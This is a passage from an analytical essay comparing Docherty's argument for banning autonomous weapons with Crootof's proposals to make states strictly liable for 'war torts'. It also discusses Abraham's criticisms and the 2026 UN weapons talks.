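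Docherty's worry about collective blame is harder to dismiss. She values convictions partly because they stop people from blaming a whole nation, and state responsibility identifies only the nation. Crootof's own example of the Treaty of Versailles supports this worry. The treaty made Germany accept responsibility for the losses of the First World War, and Germans took the clause as a national humiliation. Crootof replies that the clause would have been less humiliating if everyone had understood it as a duty to pay for damage, like a driver's after a car accident, and not as a finding of guilt. Lawyers and diplomats may make that distinction, but relatives of the dead and voters in the state that pays may not.

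Docherty's other argument rests on the right to a remedy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. She devotes a chapter to it in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which she wrote and which Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published jointly. States must prosecute the gravest violations and provide reparations, which can include rehabilitation as well as compensation.

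In the cruise ship case, the state could provide these reparations itself, even with no one to prosecute. But after setting out what states owe, Docherty considers only whether victims could hold operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers accountable. She concludes that they usually could not, and that the weapons would therefore deprive victims of their remedy. She does not ask whether a payment and an apology from the government would satisfy part of the right.

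Docherty's position on states has hardly changed in ten years. In 2015 she listed the forms of reparation in a footnote, and in 2025 she put them in the main text and added that states must provide many of them. But she still does not treat a state's responsibility as a way to fill the accountability gap.

She does add a new reason to expect one. Some autonomous weapons now rely on deep learning, and she argues that operators who cannot see how such a system makes decisions cannot predict or prevent its errors. This makes it harder to convict an operator, but it could make a claim against the state easier, because a government that deploys a weapon whose decisions no one can explain will struggle to show that it took every feasible precaution.

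Docherty has a better argument from experience than from the text of the Covenant. A right to reparation does little for people who cannot enforce it, and the families of Flight 655 lost in court and then waited years for two governments to agree. This is a reason to give victims somewhere to bring a claim, but it does not by itself require a ban.

### What governments have accepted in the UN talks

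Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 they agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force, and this principle was still part of the discussion in 2026. In March the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*Box V*, 2026) welcomed a passage in the latest draft recognising that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The draft also referred to a "chain of human command and control".

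The wording changed over the following months, but the idea remained. On 3 September, Armenia welcomed a revised draft because it kept human responsibility and accountability and a responsible human chain of command, according to an automatic transcript of the talks, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, later told diplomats that the agreed elements included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He asked that November's review conference endorse them. France had pointed out during the talks that the text was not a treaty.

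Under this principle, a navy could not excuse itself by saying that the torpedo system alone was responsible for the sinking. The principle holds that humans remain responsible, but it does not specify which human, or whether a state has to compensate the families when all its officers took reasonable care.

Russia told the same preparatory meeting that existing international law fully applies to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Existing law includes the duty to make reparation, so a government that relies on that law to resist a treaty cannot easily deny that it would have to pay for violations caused by its own weapons.

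The review conference did not turn the principle into a binding rule. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries agreed to keep talking until 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributed the weakened agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and said the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. For now, a government seeking reparation for the cruise ship would still have to rely on the general law of state responsibility.

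## Crootof's proposal to make states strictly liable

Crootof proposes that states be strictly liable for serious violations of international humanitarian law caused by their autonomous weapons, meaning that a state should pay even if everyone involved took reasonable care. The law of state responsibility already obliges a state to repair the harm its breaches cause, but victims have no dependable way to enforce that duty.

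Crootof uses "war tort" (a tort is a civil wrong) for a serious violation that makes a state responsible, whether or not anyone committed a crime. One attack can be both a war crime and a war tort. She wants a separate term because people now call almost every serious violation a "war crime", which implies that someone must be guilty.

Crootof wrote the article as a doctoral candidate at Yale. According to *Rebecca Crootof*, her staff profile at the University of Richmond School of Law, she is now a professor there and in 2024 was the first visiting scholar in ethical, legal and societal implications at DARPA, a US defence research agency.

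### Why Crootof rejects the ban

Crootof calls the lack of a war criminal in the cruise ship case "a feature, not a bug" of criminal law. Criminal law condemns people for moral wrongs, and no one involved in the sinking committed one. She therefore looks for accountability outside criminal law.

Crootof's first argument against a ban is that international law has never made a weapon's lawfulness depend on whether a court could convict someone for the harm it does. The law forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause superfluous injury. This is a good answer to writers who think the accountability gap already makes autonomous weapons unlawful. It does not refute Docherty, who asks states to adopt a new prohibition, because states can agree to ban a weapon for any reason.

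Crootof's second argument is that the weapons are useful. In the past, armies that attacked from a distance lost accuracy and made up for it with more arrows or bigger bombs, which killed more civilians. Precision weapons have reduced that problem, and she expects autonomous weapons to reduce it further. They can react faster than people, are harder to jam than remotely piloted drones, and do not act out of fear or anger. In the 2015 study, Docherty and Human Rights Watch instead hold that the combined risks outweigh any benefits.

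She also thinks a ban is unlikely to succeed. By April 2016 fourteen governments had called for one, but she notes that none was a leading military power.

Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many people whom no one had meant to hurt. Courts responded by developing modern tort law, which made it possible to compensate the injured without prohibiting the machines. She wants international law to do the same for autonomous weapons.

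### Why strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a state would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care, so the victims would bear the cost of an accident that was nobody's fault. Under strict liability, the state would have to compensate them for such an accident too.

Crootof's first reason for preferring strict liability is that fault is hard to prove. The cruise ship families would have to show that someone was careless in designing, building or using the torpedo system, and that this carelessness caused the sinking. She considers this nearly impossible with such complex software. If the state is liable in place of everyone who made or used the weapon, the families need not find out who made the mistake.

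A court could also deal with this difficulty by changing who has to prove what. In *Frameworks for Accountability* (2023), the legal scholar Haim Abraham discusses a 2022 judgment in which the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million. The court held that the burden of proof can shift to whichever side is better placed to establish a fact. A tribunal could therefore require the navy, which holds the test results and patrol records, to prove that it had been careful. This would help the families if the navy were withholding evidence of carelessness, but they would receive nothing if it proved that it had been careful.

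Her second reason is that autonomous weapons remain dangerous however careful the state is. National laws often impose strict liability on activities that carry this kind of danger, such as keeping a dangerous animal. An autonomous weapon is built to kill and selects its own targets, so it will sometimes select the wrong ones, and enemies may hack or deceive it. Crootof thinks the state should pay when these risks lead to harm, because only the state can reduce them.

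The third reason is that strict liability makes a state consider how often it uses the weapon, as well as how carefully. Suppose, using invented figures, a patrol by the torpedo system is worth $60,000 to the state. Even after every reasonable precaution, the patrol has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 million in harm, an average of $100,000 per patrol. Under a negligence rule, the careful state pays nothing for that harm, so it sends the patrol. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $100,000 for a benefit of $60,000, so it keeps the system in port, though it would still send a patrol worth $150,000.

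In principle, strict liability would also help settle the disagreement over whether the weapons do more good than harm. If Docherty is right that they do more harm, states that had to pay for all that harm would find them too expensive. But compensation would cover only the harm that victims could claim for, not an arms race or the moral wrong that Docherty sees in letting a machine decide who dies.

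The incentive also depends on states paying. If only half of such accidents led to a payment, the expected cost in the example would fall to $50,000, and the state would send the patrol because it values it at $60,000. A government at war may also value a patrol at much more than that, and the admiral who orders it does not pay the compensation personally.

In 2016 Crootof suggested that state responsibility might discourage overuse of the weapons better than individual liability would. Abraham reports that by 2022 she had come to doubt that liability would directly make states more careful, though she thought it might do so indirectly. He shares her doubts, citing his own research on how liability affects states' decisions in combat.

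### The treaty, the tribunal and the claimants

Crootof would have states negotiate a general treaty on autonomous weapons and add more specialised protocols later. A protocol on liability would confirm that the law of state responsibility applies and require each member to create liability in its own courts for both war crimes and war torts. Members might have to waive their immunity from civil suits. That immunity blocked the suits brought by the families of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655.

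The protocol could also set up a special tribunal. Crootof considers the International Court of Justice a poor forum because it can hear a case only if the states involved consent. When she wrote, 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, but China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. She thinks such states might accept a tribunal limited to autonomous weapons, because it would not expose them to other kinds of claims.

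Independent officials, whom she calls "International Representative Plaintiffs", would bring cases for the victims. Like prosecutors, they would decide which cases to pursue, and individuals and governments could ask them to act. Victims would then no longer depend on their own governments to bring a claim.

After the sinking of the cruise ship, a representative of all the families, whatever their nationality, could sue the state that owned the torpedo system. The representative would have to prove that the system sank the ship and that this was a serious violation, but not that any programmer or officer had been careless.

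The state's only defence would be contributory negligence. It would have to prove that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. If the ship's captain had ignored a warning to stay out of the area, this might count against the captain's claim, but it should not defeat the claims of passengers who knew nothing about the warning.

A country could also act alone by allowing its courts to hear war tort claims from anywhere in the world. Crootof prefers a treaty because lawsuits against foreign states cause diplomatic conflict.

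### Accidents that break no rule

Crootof's 2016 article is unclear about what a claimant must prove. She says states should be strictly liable for the actions of their autonomous weapons, but she defines a war tort as a serious violation of international humanitarian law. If the families relied on the duty to take feasible precautions, they would have to show that the navy had failed to take a feasible precaution, which is very close to proving negligence.

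Lawyers dispute whether an honest and careful mistake can break the rule against attacking civilians. If it can, the 2016 proposal would cover the careful navy. Otherwise, strict liability would make no difference. A protocol could settle the dispute by stating that an autonomous weapon's attack on civilians is a violation however careful the state was.

Even with such a clause, the 2016 proposal would not cover every civilian death. If the torpedo system attacked a real warship and the explosion also killed people on a nearby ferry, the attack might be lawful because the expected civilian harm was not excessive. Crootof asked at the end of her article whether states should also pay for such unintended harm, but left the question for later work.

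### Paying for lawful harm

In 2022 Crootof published a second article, *War Torts*, proposing that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. The proposal is no longer limited to autonomous weapons. The families of the people on the ferry would have a claim, and so would the cruise ship families even if the navy had broken no rule.

Crootof also thinks the law of armed conflict has always had an accountability gap, because no one is liable when a lawful attack unintentionally harms civilians. If so, the gap is not unique to autonomous weapons. For example, if a human pilot destroys a family's house in a lawful strike, the family has no one to hold liable. Docherty could reply that a person at least decided to attack, but the family still has no remedy.

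Crootof defends liability for lawful acts by pointing to ordinary tort law. In a passage Abraham quotes, she observes that it is lawful to own a dog, build a reservoir or put on a fireworks show, but the person who does so may still have to pay if someone is hurt. Strict liability would also avoid many legal disputes, since a tribunal would not need to decide whether the navy had taken every feasible precaution.

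Abraham reports that Crootof no longer commits herself to strict liability in her later proposal. Crootof says that strict liability favours claimants and a standard of reasonable care favours defendants, and that each might suit different circumstances. She also suggests combining a fault-based system of lawsuits with an administrative system that pays without any finding of fault.

*Implementing War Torts* (Crootof 2023) compares international tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds and national courts as ways to set up such a system. Governments already create special bodies for some conflicts, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine. Crootof objects that these bodies help only particular groups of victims with political support, and she wants a permanent system open to all civilians harmed in war.

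### Abraham's criticisms

Abraham objects that the 2022 proposal borrows too much from peacetime law. In peacetime, people may not injure each other without consent or authority, so when a very dangerous activity injures someone, a court can treat the injury itself as a sign of fault. This reasoning does not work in war, because the law permits soldiers to cause some injuries. He concludes that a state should pay only if it has broken the law of war.

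Abraham does not direct this point at the 2016 article, but it affects one of Crootof's reasons there, her comparison with very dangerous peacetime activities. It affects the 2016 proposal less than her later one, because the 2016 proposal requires a violation. Abraham's own scheme treats the violation as the fault, so the claimant does not have to prove any further carelessness. His scheme and Crootof's 2016 proposal would therefore lead to similar results in many cases, though his would allow only states to claim under international law.

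He also argues that paying for lawful harm would make the law contradict itself by treating the same deaths as both permissible and wrongful. This is less convincing, because a duty to pay does not always imply that someone did wrong. Abraham himself cites the Minnesota court in *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), which said that a starving man may take what he needs to survive without moral guilt but should pay for it when he can. He also accepts that there may be good practical reasons to compensate people for harm that was not wrongful, as workers' compensation schemes do. He still objects that such payments need their own justification and are not really tort liability.

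Abraham also criticizes the 2022 article for leaving open whether civilians or only their governments could bring claims. If only governments could, which victims received anything would still depend on politics. The independent representatives in Crootof's 2016 plan would have avoided this problem. Abraham proposes that states let civilians sue in national courts. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) likewise argues that the policy reasons for states' near-total immunity are inadequate.

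### Whether states would agree

Crootof's main evidence that states would accept liability is that many already pay voluntarily. Under laws dating from 1918 and 1942, the United States compensates some people whom its forces harm abroad. Officials who handle these claims often find ways around the legal exclusions, presumably because they think payment serves American interests. NATO members have also agreed that people in a country hosting allied troops can claim for damage those troops cause.

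These examples show that governments will pay, but not that they will accept a duty to pay large sums to anyone their weapons harm. Crootof cites a report that the United States paid about $32 million to civilian victims and their families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. That is roughly half of what it paid for the passengers of Flight 655. A government that pays voluntarily can choose the recipients and the amounts, and it may not want to give up that control. The NATO agreement covers allies that have accepted each other's troops, so it is weak evidence of what states would promise their enemies.

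An American scheme for military contractors comes closer to what Crootof needs. According to *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, the United States has for eighty years required employers or the government to compensate contractors injured by the hazards of war. The article proposes a similar scheme for any civilian harmed by a state's military operations. The existing scheme shows a government can accept a regular duty to pay for war injuries, but it covers only people who work for that government's side.

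States may be unwilling to accept this liability, since they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage and few have come into force. Crootof replies that they have more reason to accept it for autonomous weapons. When states reject liability for pollution, the result is usually no liability at all. But if an autonomous weapon caused a massacre and there was no civil remedy, she expects that public anger would lead courts to stretch criminal law until it covered someone, so states should prefer to pay compensation.

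Her prediction may be right, but it gives powerful states little reason to sign a treaty, because a government that does not expect to hand its officers over to a foreign court has little to fear from a broader criminal law. The states with the most autonomous weapons would also be the most likely defendants. Crootof argues that these states will reject a ban because they value the weapons, and they could reject strict liability for the same reason. Strict liability would be easier to accept than a ban because it would let them keep the weapons, but in November 2026 they would not agree even to negotiate binding rules.

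### Docherty's objection to payment without blame

Docherty published her objection to no-fault compensation in April 2015, more than a year before Crootof's article, while discussing schemes for other autonomous technologies. She added that even strict liability would not provide the deterrence and retribution she thinks the law requires. In Human Rights Watch's December 2016 reply to critics, she repeated her objection to no-fault schemes and said it was hard to imagine many governments accepting one. Her discussion of compensation there does not address war torts.

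Docherty's doubt about governments applies fully to Crootof's proposal, though it also applies to the ban Docherty wants. Her objection about deterrence is weaker. In 2015 Docherty and Human Rights Watch accepted that civil liability provides "a degree of deterrence". A compensation fund might provide none if every state paid the same amount into it whatever its weapons did. Under Crootof's proposal, the state that sank the cruise ship would pay for it, so it would have a reason to test the system better or use it less. This incentive might be weak if states paid too little or paid unreliably, but it would not depend on anyone being blamed.

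Docherty also says that compensation alone does not assign legal responsibility or recognise victims as people who have been wronged. The 2016 proposal would largely do both, because a tribunal would declare that the state had violated the law in killing the passengers. Her objection has more force against the 2022 proposal, because a family that received an administrative payment after a lawful attack would get no finding that anyone had wronged them.

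Neither proposal would provide the moral condemnation that Docherty wants, and Crootof deliberately leaves it out. A ban would not provide it in the cruise ship case either, but it would keep the torpedo system out of service. Strict liability would do that only if the state expected its patrols to cost more than they were worth.
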